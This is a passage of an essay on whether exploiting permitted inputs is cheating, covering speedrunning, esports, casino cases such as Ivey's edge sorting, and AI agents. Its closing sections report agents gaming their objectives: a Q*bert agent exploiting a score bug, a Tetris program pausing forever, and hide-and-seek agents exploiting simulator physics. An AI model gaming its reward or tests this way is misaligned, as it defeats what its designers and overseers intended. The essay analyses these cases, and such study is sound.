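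A plain keyboard can send every command that a Snap Tap keyboard sends, and a very good player could sometimes match the Snap Tap timing. The server receives only key events, so it has no direct evidence of what the player's fingers did. Valve did not explain in its notice how its detection works, but regularity is the obvious clue. Over two hundred changes of direction in a match, a person will leave gaps and overlaps of many different lengths, while an automated keyboard can make every change without either. Because this evidence is statistical, a kick from one match is a suitably mild penalty.

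### Trackmania at reduced speed

In May 2021 a video maker called Wirtual and a programmer called donadigo alleged that some of the best-known drivers in the racing game *Trackmania* had set records with the game running slower than normal. The accused drivers had not automated anything. *Trackmania* saves each attempt as a replay file. The forum post *Trackmania Nations/United are now internally TASable* explains that this file consists only of inputs and always reproduces the same drive.

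Slowing the game helps a driver react in less game time and steer more finely. Let $v$ be the game's speed as a fraction of normal speed. A driver who needs 0.2 seconds to react loses only $0.2v$ seconds of game time, which is 0.12 seconds at $v = 0.6$. If she taps the steering keys $r$ times per real second, the replay contains $r/v$ taps per second of game time, so 8 taps a second become 13.3 at $v = 0.6$. The replay plays at normal speed, and Rock Paper Shotgun's *Top-ranked Trackmania players cheated by slowing down their games* notes that it doesn't reveal the slowdown. Any player could have sent each input in the file, but the driver sent them more slowly than the file implies.

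The investigators noticed this rate. Donadigo had written a tool that extracts the inputs from a replay, and someone asked to see the inputs from a run by Riolu, one of the top-ranked drivers and a popular streamer. The steering was so jittery that the investigators first suspected a fault in the tool, but they tested it and found none.

To find out what was humanly possible, investigators tried to establish how fast the best players can tap left and right on a keyboard, a controller and a steering wheel. GGRecon's *Did The Biggest TrackMania Streamer Get Caught Cheating?* describes how they then used a script to search the replays available on TrackMania Exchange for twitchy steering. They also compared Riolu's driving on his livestream with runs he had recorded offline and submitted, and found that the offline runs were the ones with the unnatural inputs.

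The comparison with the livestream is better evidence than the tapping speed alone, because an unusually quick driver, or one with a faulty keyboard, would produce odd inputs on stream too. A different device at home could still explain the contrast, so it matters that the investigators tested several kinds. Their method can also miss a careful cheat. If someone taps 6 times a second with the game at 80% speed, the file records 7.5 taps a second, which a person might well reach at full speed.

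Press reports differ slightly on the number of people accused. PC Gamer's *Cheating allegations catch up with some of Trackmania's fastest drivers* mentions seven top racers, while GGRecon's account adds up to eight. The game's developer also checked 15 years' worth of records for cheating, according to PC Gamer's *Trackmania dev analyses 15 years' worth of records to root-out the cheaters*.

### Reading the game's memory

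Some aids only give the player more information, without changing the commands or their timing. One example is a RAM-watch, a program that displays values from the game's memory while the game runs. Speed Demos Archive bans it during a run, even though it changes nothing, under a rule against interacting with the game other than through gameplay.

Players use a RAM-watch mainly to predict chance events. Suppose that whenever a guard in Lantern Hill reaches the end of his beat, the program replaces its current "random" number $r$ with the remainder when $5r + 3$ is divided by 16. If the new number is 8 or more, the guard turns toward the courier; otherwise, he turns away. A player whose RAM-watch shows 10 can work out that the next number is 5, because $5 \times 10 + 3 = 53$ and $53 - 48 = 5$. She then knows that the guard will turn away and can run past him without waiting to see.

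Hemmingsen says runners may manipulate random numbers as long as no outside system helps them. A runner could do this in Lantern Hill, where the formula produces all sixteen numbers from 0 to 15 in a fixed order before repeating. Four guards in a row turn toward the courier at only one point in that order (12, 15, 14, 9), and the next three numbers are 0, 3 and 2. A runner who has memorised the order and sees four guards turn toward her therefore knows that the next three will turn away. She has the same information as the player with the RAM-watch, but she is within the rules because she got it from the screen.

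The ban therefore applies to information received during a run, and runners may still study beforehand. They regularly copy tricks from tool-assisted runs, and some spend months learning to perform them by hand.

### Which machine, and whose bug

The same rule at Speed Demos Archive covers removing or altering a disc or cartridge while the game is running. In *Ocarina of Time*, a player can make Link glitch in a useful way by lifting one side of the cartridge in its slot. Hemmingsen classes this with hardware modification. Lifting the cartridge disturbs the electrical contacts the console uses to read the game, so the player interferes with $f$ without pressing a button.

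A powerful computer can shorten a run because it reduces loading times and the slowdown that occurs in many games when there is too much to draw. Competitive runs therefore usually have to take place on the console the game was released for. Runners may still reduce the slowdown from inside the game, for example by turning the camera so that it shows fewer objects.

Speed Demos Archive mostly refuses runs on unofficial emulators because these emulators give the player the means to make a tool-assisted run, often include RAM-watch, and in many cases get the console's timing slightly wrong. The site is more concerned with fair comparison than with original hardware, and it accepts official emulators such as Nintendo's Virtual Console. It also accepts DOSBox, which is often the only reasonable way to play old PC games.

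TASVideos can't avoid emulators because its runs depend on them, so it requires that any bug a run uses be in the game and not in the emulator. Suppose an emulator's rounding error makes the blast in Lantern Hill throw the courier 14 pixels a frame instead of 12. He can then get through the wall from pixels 96 and 97 as well as from 98 and 99. A run may go through from 98 or 99, because the loose wall test is a bug in the game, but not from 96 or 97, which work only because of the emulator's error.

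Under this rule, the site will replace a published run that relies on a known emulator bug with one that avoids the bug, even if the new run is slower. An older version of TASVideos' *Movie Rules*, replaced in 2021, explains that the runs should show "what could theoretically be done on a real console". Authors unsure about a bug were to try it on a real console or a more accurate emulator.

By the same reasoning, authors may choose an old release of a game because it contains a glitch that the developers later fixed, since the glitch existed on real machines. With a few exceptions, they may not run a European game made for 50 frames a second at 60, because that would shorten the time without any better play. For example, 30,000 frames take ten minutes at 50 frames a second but 8 minutes 20 seconds at 60.

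### Tool-assisted runs and what their makers claim

A tool-assisted run keeps the limit on the machine but drops those on timing and information. Its maker can spend an hour on one frame and look up any value in memory. TASVideos' *Hoax ’n cheat FAQ*, which the site keeps as a historic page, responds to the charge that such runs are fake. It defines a fake as something that isn't what it is claimed to be, such as a glass jewel sold as a diamond. Makers of tool-assisted runs don't claim to have played in real time, so by that definition their runs aren't fakes. The FAQ does concede that they "cheat the games", in the sense that programmers expected a player with human limits.

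This defence works only while the run is labelled as tool-assisted. Someone could play the same file of inputs into a console, film the screen and send the video to Speed Demos Archive as her own playing. Every frame would match the labelled run, but hers would be a fraud because she would have lied about how she made the inputs. Players there compete on dexterity and nerve under pressure, and her run would need neither. Speed Demos Archive urges its readers to teach their friends the difference between tool-assisted runs and runs played by hand.

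*Trackmania* has both ordinary records and an open leaderboard for tool-assisted ones, which players make with a program called TMInterface. Its supplier, donadigo, offers it on his own page and has also exposed drivers who slowed the game down for ordinary records. These actions are consistent because the tool-assisted leaderboard permits such help, and slow motion would be a fairly modest form of it.

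### AlphaStar's action rate and camera

Human players have some of these limits naturally, because their hands tire and they can see only one screen at a time, but an agent has them only if its makers add them. The best-known argument over how to add them concerned AlphaStar, a program by the AI company DeepMind that played the strategy game *StarCraft II*. In the game, two players command armies in real time on a map much larger than the screen, so they have to keep moving the camera. Professionals perform several hundred actions a minute.

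In January 2019 DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, each by five games to nil. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than its opponents. But it received information about every visible unit on the map at once, without moving a camera. Enemy units out of its own units' sight stayed hidden.

Critics objected that the average was misleading. Professionals click the same order many times out of habit, so many of their actions do nothing, whereas AlphaStar's were precise and rarely wasted. DeepMind had capped AlphaStar at 50 actions in any five seconds, or 600 a minute, with lower rates over longer periods. The five-second cap allowed all 50 actions within one second, a rate of 3,000 a minute. In some fights AlphaStar did exceed 1,000 a minute, steering several groups of units at once in a way no person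 could. DeepMind answered that AlphaStar reacted more slowly than professionals, taking about 350 milliseconds, and that it had won mainly through better decisions.

A version of AlphaStar that had to move the camera then lost a live game to Komincz. The result is weak evidence of how much the wider view had helped, because it was a single game and that version had trained for only about a week. DeepMind kept the camera requirement for the version it described in *Nature* in October 2019, and tightened the cap to 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. That version reached the game's Grandmaster league and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

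The later limits answered the main complaints, but not all of them, since a program's clicks still land exactly where it aims. No cap can make a program exactly match the physical limits of a human player, and how close it needs to come depends on what the contest is for. A test of strategy needs strict limits on speed, because otherwise fast clicking can win games that good planning alone would have lost. AlphaStar did not cheat, because it used the interface that DeepMind had given it. The critics objected to DeepMind's choice of interface and to what the company concluded from the wins.

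### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

Speed matters much less in a turn-based game, but the limit on information remains, and for an agent it includes what it can remember. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of small, abstract, turn-based games without instructions. An agent must learn by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players.

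An agent built on a language model plays through a harness, the software that determines what the agent sees, remembers and can do. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same set of games.

The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model carry forward any notes it chooses to write. Any reasoning the model leaves out of its notes is lost by the next move. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and replaces the record with a summary when it grows too long (compaction).

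In July, OpenAI had complained about the effect of such differences. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and switching on compaction raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

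Astra's two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The comparison is 62.7% against 98.6% at the highest setting and 17.5% against 98.0% at the "low" setting. Astra evidently needed to reason far more when it kept losing its earlier reasoning.

Neither figure involves cheating. The games were the same, and ARC Prize gives human testers the same input actions as the models, through buttons and keys. By default it switches off extra tools such as code execution and web search, and it discloses any exceptions. The second harness only let Astra keep its own earlier reasoning, as people do, and gave it no answers.

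It is less clear which score compares models with people more fairly. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies, and believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But under the Standard harness a model has written notes and loses the memory of its own thinking, while the human testers kept that memory and had no scratch pad. The Provider Adapter harness therefore seems closer for comparing a model with a person.

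Scores can mislead when they are reported without naming the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web acknowledges that its own coverage did the same. With the same kind of harness for both models, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and names the harness for each. Its example of a real violation is a submission that targets the evaluation games themselves, for which it can remove the result and permanently ban the offender.

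## Whether permitted inputs can still amount to cheating

A runner who goes through the wall in Lantern Hill can say in her defence that she pressed the buttons the game gave her and the program produced the result. This argument is fairly strong. To cheat, a player has to do something that isn't allowed. The developers decided everything that can happen in the game, and they could have written a better test if they had wanted the wall to stop every courier. Nobody altered the program, and her rivals' copies respond to the same four buttons in the same way, so she can't do anything that they can't. Anyone who still calls her a cheat must be appealing to the designers' intentions, which they never published and she never promised to respect.

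If this argument is sound, a player who uses only permitted inputs cannot cheat through what she does in the game, though she could still lie about it afterwards. The argument fits speedrunning best, and Hemmingsen makes the most careful case for it there.

### Code as physics

Hemmingsen calls speedrunning a metagame, a game that players make out of an existing one by adding their own goals and rules. The software is only the place where the metagame happens, as water is for water polo. The programmers, like the builders of a swimming pool or a racetrack, decide what the place is like but have no say in who wins there. Similarly, a reader who starts a book with the last chapter breaks no rule, even if the author wanted the chapters read in order.

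Runners sometimes say that "code is law", meaning that whatever the code allows is permissible. Hemmingsen accepts the slogan but reads "law" as a law of nature. He compares runners to the American high jumper Dick Fosbury, who won the 1968 Olympic title by going over the bar backwards and head first. Other jumpers hadn't thought of trying this before, and now nearly all of them do it. Fosbury used the laws of physics in a way nobody expected, and a runner who slips through a wall does the same with the laws of her game.

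The glitch looks worse than the Fosbury Flop because its effects are so much bigger. Hemmingsen attributes this to the quality of the physics. Programmers write code that is good enough for ordinary play, and strange things happen outside that range, whereas real physics never lets a rugby player walk through an opponent. Hemmingsen therefore rejects two comparisons by James Newman, a writer on video games. Newman likened rocket-jumping, in which a player is propelled by the blast of her own explosives, to taking performance-enhancing drugs, and completing a game's objectives out of order to finding a short cut and missing half the race.

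In a note, Hemmingsen raises the objection that the people who made the rules of high jumping accepted the Flop, while the programmers presumably did not want anyone to walk through their walls. He replies that runners, not programmers, make the rules of speedrunning. His best evidence is that when a developer releases an update that removes a popular glitch, runners often require everyone to use the older version. This would make little sense if they thought the developer had authority over their races.

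Another objection is that if the code permits everything it makes possible, nothing is left to forbid, but a game in Suits's sense needs rules that forbid the easy way. Hemmingsen answers that the easiest way to reach the ending is to hack the program so that it loads the final scene at once, and runners give this up for the sake of the race. Restrictions such as their bans on modified hardware and altered code limit how a player may act on the program, while their ban on cheat codes concerns the designers' intentions. He limits the word "allows" in a similar way. A book allows its owner to tear out pages in the sense that this is physically possible, but doing so isn't a way of reading the book.

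This all seems right about speedrunning, but the comparison with physics undermines the defence it was meant to support. It was physically possible for Fosbury to go over the bar backwards, and it is also physically possible for a gymnast to somersault over it from a two-footed take-off, which the rules forbid. The Flop was legal because the rules required a one-footed take-off and did not specify which part of the body had to cross the bar first. In the same way, if code is physics, "the program allowed it" means only that the wall trick is possible. Permission has to come from somewhere else, and in Hemmingsen's account it comes from the other runners.

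### Splitting the category

Runners permit even exploits that wreck the existing competition. In *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City*, they found a way to take over the pointer that determines which instruction the program carries out next, which let them send the game straight to its closing credits. Hemmingsen reports that the record for finishing by any means fell from around 53 minutes to 12. In *Ocarina of Time*, a "wrong warp", which sends the hero to an area the designers did not intend, cut the record from 46 minutes to 21. Both figures were already out of date when he published them in 2020.

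Someone who had spent years perfecting a 53-minute route might well have felt robbed, but the runners let the runs that used the trick stand and kept it in the open category. They also set up a category without it, called "no-SSU" after the glitch's technical name, script stack underflow. *Ocarina of Time* similarly got a category without wrong warps. Hemmingsen compares this to swimming, where the front crawl took over the freestyle events and breaststroke survived in its own events. Nobody thinks the crawl is cheating, but swimmers may not use it in a breaststroke race.

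Even the restricted categories ban fewer glitches than their names suggest, and Hemmingsen says he knows of none that bans most glitches. For example, when he wrote, the "No Major Glitches" record for *Morrowind* was 4 minutes and 56 seconds, although the role-playing game has nearly 450 quests and an island with an elaborate history to explore.

Splitting works because speedrunners rarely race side by side. Their times sit on a list, which moderators can re-sort later without taking anything away from anyone. A runner also chooses her category, and by entering the open one she accepts in advance whatever the program turns out to do, including tricks that nobody has found yet. If a rival finds a new trick, she can usually learn it from the video within days. So the runner at the wall can say that her rivals accepted such tricks, which is a better defence than saying that the program allowed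 them.

A match between two teams has none of these features. It produces one winner, the losing team can't switch to another category at half-time, and the match ends before they can learn the trick.

### Two rulings in *Counter-Strike*

At the DreamHack Winter tournament in 2014, the Swedish team Fnatic met the French team LDLC in a *Counter-Strike* quarter-final. On the deciding map, Fnatic won only three of the first fifteen rounds. In the second half, its players began climbing on one another's shoulders to lift one of them to a spot where he could see and shoot across much of the map. Fnatic came back to win 16 rounds to 13.

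The climb used only walking, crouching and jumping, and standing on a team-mate is a normal tactic in the game. LDLC complained that the spot the player reached relied on faults in the map. It said he stood on an invisible ledge, could see through surfaces that should have been solid, and could not be hit from some angles. The organisers decided that the boost broke the tournament's rules. They first ordered the teams to replay the second half, and then the whole map, because LDLC had also used a doubtful boost. Fnatic withdrew, and LDLC went on to win the tournament.

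Here permitted inputs produced an illegal result, because both teams had entered under rules that banned some positions. It is less clear whether Fnatic *cheated*. Its players had kept their discovery secret, as a chess player does with a prepared opening, but they used it in front of the referees and a large audience. They did not cheat by Fraleigh's definition, which requires an attempt to escape detection. The organisers' response was consistent with that definition, since they set aside a result but banned nobody.

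The other case, in professional *Counter-Strike*, ended in bans. A coach may connect to the match as a spectator and watch what his own players see. A bug could instead leave the coach's camera fixed at one point on the map, from which he might see the opposing team's movements. In September 2020 the Esports Integrity Commission, which investigates cheating and match-fixing in competitive gaming, sanctioned 37 coaches for using the bug. Their bans ran from a little under four months to three years, with longer bans for heavier use and reductions for coaches who admitted using it. Investigators found the coaches by searching recordings of old matches.

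The bug could appear without the coach trying to trigger it, so he may not have used any forbidden input. He was entitled to join the server. A coach who told the referee that his camera was stuck did nothing wrong, but one who kept watching was taking information that the other team had every reason to think he didn't have. He can't defend himself by saying that his inputs were permitted, because the complaint was that he kept watching.

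The competitors in both disputes had accepted the rules. Gamblers have used the defence in harder conditions, against casinos that had no rule about the trick in question and wanted their money back.

### The video poker bug in *United States v. Kane*

According to the law firm Orrick (2013), John Kane came across a bug in video poker machines by playing a great deal of video poker. The machines were International Game Technology's Game King model. Reason's *Video Poker 'Hackers' Cleared of Federal Charges* explains that by pressing the buttons in a particular order, he could return to a hand he had already won and have the machine pay it again at ten times its original value. A $500 win, for example, would pay $5,000. Kane and a friend, Andre Nestor, took hundreds of thousands of dollars from casinos in Nevada and Pennsylvania before a casino in Las Vegas became suspicious. Police arrested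 Kane in July 2009.

Federal prosecutors obtained an indictment against the two men in January 2011. Ifrah Law's *Taking Advantage of a Video Poker Glitch Can Land you in Jail* (2013) says each man was charged with one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud and one count of computer fraud. The computer fraud charge came under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, which applies to people who use a computer without authorization or exceed the authorization they have. Prosecutors alleged that the two men exceeded their authorization by exploiting the bug.

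The Volokh Conspiracy's *Magistrate Judge Concludes That Fraud Scheme Using Video Poker Machine Falls Outside* (2012), a post on a legal blog, objects to that theory. If using a programming error to commit fraud automatically counts as unauthorized access, then the Act's words about authorization add nothing, and it covers every fraud that involves a computer. In October 2012 the magistrate judge recommended dismissing the hacking charges. One of his two reasons was narrower, as he thought the machines were not the kind of computer that the Act protects.

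The prosecutors dropped those charges in May 2013. Card Player's *Hacking Charges Dropped Against Two Men Who Allegedly Exploited Bug* quotes their request to dismiss "Counts 2 and 3". Dismissing them left only the conspiracy charge, with a trial due in August. That trial never took place, and in November a judge granted the government's request to drop the conspiracy charge too.

The defence had argued that Kane and Nestor did nothing illegal because, in Softpedia's summary, they simply pressed the machine's buttons in a certain sequence. No court decided whether the men had defrauded anyone, let alone whether they had cheated, so the outcome was not a victory for that argument. The case does suggest that a law against break-ins is poorly suited to people who press the ordinary buttons of a machine they were invited to use.

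*Computer Crime Law Goes to the Casino* (2013), a post on the law blog Laboratorium, calls the case hard in the way that all cases under the Act are hard. One difficulty is that a casino tells customers what they may do partly through what the machine lets them do, and this machine was faulty. Still, Kane could hardly have believed that the casino meant to pay him ten times for a hand it had already paid. Someone who asks a faulty cash machine for $20, receives $200 and comes back every evening is in much the same position, because he uses only the keypad but knows that the bank has not agreed to give him the extra money.

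### Slot machine handles in Nevada

Harold Lyons played older slot machines, in which pulling a handle spins three reels. On some worn or misaligned machines, an unusual pull could keep a reel from moving, a technique gamblers call handle popping. A witness in *Lyons v. State* (Supreme Court of Nevada, 1989) had watched Lyons slowly pull the handle about two-thirds of the way down with his right hand, then tap it lightly with his left. One such pull held the first reel in place, and the next held the second as well.

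Holding reels can greatly increase the chance of a jackpot. Suppose each reel has 20 positions, one of which shows a jackpot bar. When all three reels spin freely, the chance of three bars is 1 in $20^3 = 8{,}000$. If the player can keep a bar on the first reel, he needs only two more, and the chance rises to 1 in 400. With bars held on two reels, it is 1 in 20.

Prosecutors charged Lyons with cheating at gambling and with being a habitual criminal, which could have meant life in prison. They dropped the charges in a deal under which he accepted a conviction for attempting to obtain money by false pretences, a crime that everyone involved knew he had not committed. He received a five-year sentence.

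On appeal, the question was whether Nevada's definition of cheating gave a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice that handle popping was a crime. Under the statute, to cheat was to "alter the selection of criteria which determine" the result of a game or its payments. The court had already held that this clearly covers card crimping, in which a player bends cards to recognise them later. By three votes to two, it held that handle popping is different. The player doesn't damage the machine or add anything to it. There was no written or unwritten rule about how customers should pull a handle, and a beginner might discover the trick by accident. The majority compared the handle popper to a card counter, who keeps track of the cards already dealt, and to a player who profits when a careless dealer lets his cards show. In its view, all of them only take advantage of what the game gives them.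 The court cancelled the conviction and ordered Lyons's release.

That is almost the speedrunner's defence, and the dissenting judges did not accept it. They thought anyone of ordinary intelligence would understand that a method of play that lets only one reel spin alters what determines the result.

The state's lawmakers responded within four weeks by making it a crime to manipulate any part of a gaming device, with intent to cheat, in a manner contrary to its "designed and normal operational purpose". The law specifically mentioned the pull of a slot machine handle. The Supreme Court of Nevada still reversed the conviction of another handle popper, Timothy Childs, in *Childs v. State* (1991), because nobody had defined the "normal" pull he was supposed to have departed from. It reversed two more of his convictions in *Childs v. State* (1993), adding that an intention to cheat can't turn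 a lawful act into a crime.

Justice Springer, who had voted to free Lyons, dissented both times. In 1993 he had testimony from a casino surveillance agent that the reels normally stop at random, but that when a player holds a cherry in place on a machine that pays for cherries, "there's no chance of not winning". Springer proposed that players could pull the handle as fast or as slowly as they liked, but that knowingly destroying the machine's randomness was cheating. A card counter doesn't do this, because the shuffled cards still come out in random order.

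Springer's distinction is better than the majority's comparison, because a card counter predicts the game more accurately, while a handle popper changes what will happen. Nevada's law has since moved toward Springer's view. The statute published by the Nevada Legislature still contains the clause about handles, and Shouse Law, a defence law firm, now quotes a definition of cheating that includes altering "the elements of chance".

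The majority's separate and stronger reason was that the state should not imprison people under a law they could not have understood. But that reason concerns punishment. The judges accepted that a casino might refuse to let card counters play even though they commit no crime, and presumably it could do the same to handle poppers. *Lyons* therefore supports the defence from permitted inputs less than some of its language suggests, because a court can find a criminal law too vague to apply to a trick without finding that the trick is fair play.

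### Ivey and the turned cards

Phil Ivey, an American professional gambler, won £7.7 million at Crockfords, a London casino, in August 2012 without touching the cards. The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Ivey v Genting Casinos (UK) Ltd t/a Crockfords* (2017) describes in detail how he did it, most of which he freely admitted.

The game was punto banco, a form of baccarat. A croupier deals cards to two positions, called "player" and "banker", and the hand closer to nine wins. Customers bet on either position before the deal and make no further decisions. The casino has an advantage of 1.24 percent on one position and 1.06 percent on the other. If the first card, which always goes to "player", is a seven, eight or nine, that position will probably win. A customer who knew before betting whether the first card was one of these could turn the casino's advantage into one of about 6.5 percent for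 himself. At Ivey's highest stake of £150,000 a hand, that would turn an average loss of around £1,900 a hand into an average win of about £9,750.

The cards that Ivey asked for had a tiny flaw. The machine that cut them had left slightly more of the pattern showing along one long edge of the back than along the other. To use this, he needed the high cards to face one way and the rest the other, but only the croupier could handle them. His companion, Cheung Yin Sun, therefore pretended to be superstitious. As the croupier revealed each card, Sun called it "good" or "not good" and asked her to turn it accordingly, to change their luck. Casinos put up with such requests from rich customers, and the croupier did not know she was sorting the cards. Ivey then said he had won with those cards and wanted to keep playing with them. He had earlier asked for a shuffling machine, which mixes the cards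 without rotating them.

The first card was high far more often when Ivey bet on "player" after Sun had finished sorting the cards. The high cards are sevens, eights and nines, which make up 12 of the 52 cards in a pack, or 23 percent. While Sun was still sorting, Ivey bet on "player" 23 times, and the first card was high for 8 of those bets. Over the next five sets of cards, he made 127 such bets, and the first card was high for 105, or 83 percent.

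Crockfords worked out what had happened from its video recordings, returned Ivey's £1 million deposit and refused to pay the winnings. Ivey sued. Both sides agreed that a bet includes an unspoken promise not to cheat, so the case depended on whether he had cheated. His lawyers argued that cheating requires dishonesty, and the trial judge had accepted that Ivey sincerely believed his method was legitimate.

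The five judges ruled unanimously against Ivey. They thought it unwise to define cheating, but said that it normally involves a deliberate act to gain an advantage that is "objectively improper, given the nature, parameters and rules (formal or informal) of the game". On this test, the player's own opinion does not settle whether he cheated. The act does not have to be dishonest either. A runner who trips a rival in full view of the crowd is cheating, but few people would call him dishonest. Ivey called his profession "advantage play", but that term leaves open whether the advantage was fair.

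This was easy to apply. Punto banco is a game of pure chance, in which neither the customer nor the casino is supposed to know what card comes next. If Ivey had secretly arranged the cards himself, nobody would have doubted that he was cheating, and he achieved the same result by tricking the croupier into arranging them for him. The court accepted that merely noticing the flaw and betting on it might not have been cheating, but Ivey had taken "positive steps to fix the deck".

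Every step was a permitted input in its way. A customer at Crockfords could ask for a certain kind of card, a shuffling machine or a lucky gesture, and the staff could have refused but agreed each time. Ivey might have argued, like the speedrunner, that the house had let him do it. But the croupier didn't know that she was sorting the cards, so she had agreed only to humour a superstition.

Ivey and the handle poppers did much the same thing to a game of chance, yet Ivey lost his case and they won theirs, partly because Ivey deceived someone and they did not. The courts were also answering different questions. The defendant in Nevada faced prison, and the judges asked whether he could have known beforehand that his conduct was a crime. The London case was about who should keep the money, so the judges could apply the standards of the game without a written rule.

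### What turns a permitted input into cheating

Interfering with chance can't be enough by itself to count as cheating, because speedrunners do it all the time. In *Final Fantasy VII*, monsters attack at apparently random moments, and Hemmingsen describes how runners avoid them by opening and closing a menu at particular spots, which changes the hidden numbers that control the attacks. They make a random event predictable, as Ivey did. Nobody minds, because the runners have agreed to race through the game as it is, including its random numbers. Crockfords, by contrast, had agreed to a bet on cards that neither side could know.

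The same trick can therefore be fair in one setting and cheating in another. In Lantern Hill, under the formula given earlier, the next three guards always turn away after four in a row have turned toward the courier. A runner who has memorised this may use it in a race. Now suppose she offers a friend a bet that the next three guards will all turn away. The friend believes that each guard is equally likely to turn either way, so he works out the chance as $(1/2)^3 = 1/8$ and offers odds of seven to one. If they have both just watched four guards turn toward the courier, she is using knowledge that he could have had too. This may be sharp practice, but it is close to merely noticing the flaw, which the UK judges thought might not be cheating. If instead she plays on alone until the fourth guard has turned, pauses the game and then calls him in, telling him that she hasn't touched it, she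 has arranged the outcome and hidden the arrangement, as Ivey did, even though she has used only the game's own buttons.

Deception alone doesn't make a play cheating either. Poker players bluff, and a bridge player may lead an odd card to mislead her opponents about her hand, but everyone at the table chose a game in which people do this. The trial judge in Ivey's case thought that feigning superstition was not cheating on its own. A lie matters when it gets the other side to accept something that the game did not already expose them to, such as a sorted pack or a race against an edited video.

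The other facts therefore depend on agreement. A permitted input becomes cheating when a player knowingly uses it to gain something that the other people in the game have not agreed to allow. Hiding the act is good evidence that she knows they have not agreed, though Fraleigh and the UK judges differ on whether cheating requires concealment. In the open category of a speedrun, the other runners have agreed to allow nearly everything the program makes possible. In a *Counter-Strike* match, the players have agreed to what the tournament's rules allow. When no rule covers the point, what people have agreed to has to be inferred from the kind of game, which was easy for punto banco and can be very hard for a week-old video game.

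Inferring an agreement is risky, because the side that has just lost will always be tempted to claim there was one. Casinos would say that they don't consent to card counting, yet a card counter uses only what the dealer shows him. So a trick isn't cheating just because one party dislikes it or wishes it had thought of a rule sooner. The Nevada judges' concern about notice is a useful check even outside criminal law. When a player openly uses a trick that no rule mentions, organisers can reasonably replay the match or put the run in a new category, and write a rule for next time. Banning her requires more, such as evidence that she knew her opponents would have objected and hid the trick from them.

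## Whether an artificial agent that exploits a game is cheating

To ban a player for a trick that no rule mentions, organisers need some evidence that she knew her opponents would object. They could hardly find such evidence about an agent that learned a game purely from its score, since nobody told it any rules. People who watch such agents still call them cheats. The best-known cases are old for the field, but the agents' makers described them in enough detail for readers to judge whether they cheated.

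### A million points in *Q\*bert*

In *Q\*bert*, a 1982 arcade game, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. Each cube changes colour when the player lands on it, and the player completes the level by changing them all while dodging enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tested an evolution strategy, a very simple training method from the 1970s, on a home version of the game and seven other Atari titles.

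The policy was a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. It received four recent screen images, in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and returned a joystick movement. In each round of training, the program made 798 copies of the network, changed the numbers in each by small random amounts, and ran each copy through one game. It then averaged the 50 highest-scoring copies, giving more weight to the better ones, to get the network for the next round. The program used the scores only to rank the copies, and the training included no explanation of why a copy had scored well and no description of the game's levels, enemies or rules.

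Training produced two odd strategies. In one, the agent collected some points and then stopped completing levels. It waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy brought enough points to earn another, so it could repeat the trick over and over while every game mechanic worked normally.

The other strategy used a bug. The agent completed the first level and then jumped from cube to cube, apparently at random. For reasons the researchers did not know, the game did not move on to the second level. The cubes began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before the researchers' time limit ended the game.

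The trick was unreliable. The finished network played 30 games, each starting with up to 30 idle moves, and 22 ended with a low score. The average was 263,242, about what eight games of 960,000 points and 22 of 10,000 would give. The other two training runs, which used the same method for the same time, averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

In the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade original, said the blinking of the cubes "certainly doesn't look right", but he didn't know the home version's code and doubted that the arcade machine would do the same. His comment is good evidence that the designers of *Q\*bert* never intended this, but it doesn't identify the fault.

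### A paused game of *Tetris* and a ride on a box

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays Nintendo games. Murphy played each game briefly, and the program searched the recording for values in the console's memory that tended to go up. It was not given a score to maximise, so it treated a rise in those values as progress. It then used an emulator to try many possible continuations and kept the ones that raised the values most.

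This worked well for *Super Mario Bros.* but terribly for *Tetris*, in which the player must pack falling pieces into complete rows to keep the pile from reaching the top. The program stacked the pieces worse than chance and never completed a row. Murphy suspects that it placed pieces quickly because each one earns a few points. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, the program paused the game and left it paused.

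The program could press pause only because it built its play from short sequences in Murphy's recordings, and he had pressed the start button to get through the menus. In *Bubble Bobble*, with one life left, it paused for about a thousand frames until its random search found a promising continuation, then resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy disliked the pausing but did not feel good about simply banning the button.

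OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents exploited a simulator rather than a commercial game. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained a team of hiders and a team of seekers in a simulated yard with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders received 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite score, and neither team received points for touching a box.

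After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes and locking them in place. After about 100 million, the seekers were using ramps to jump in. The hiders soon learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the yard and lock them there, and the researchers expected the contest to end. But after 380 million games, the seekers had learned to carry a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground, and a box it was gripping moved with it. The hiders responded by locking the boxes too.

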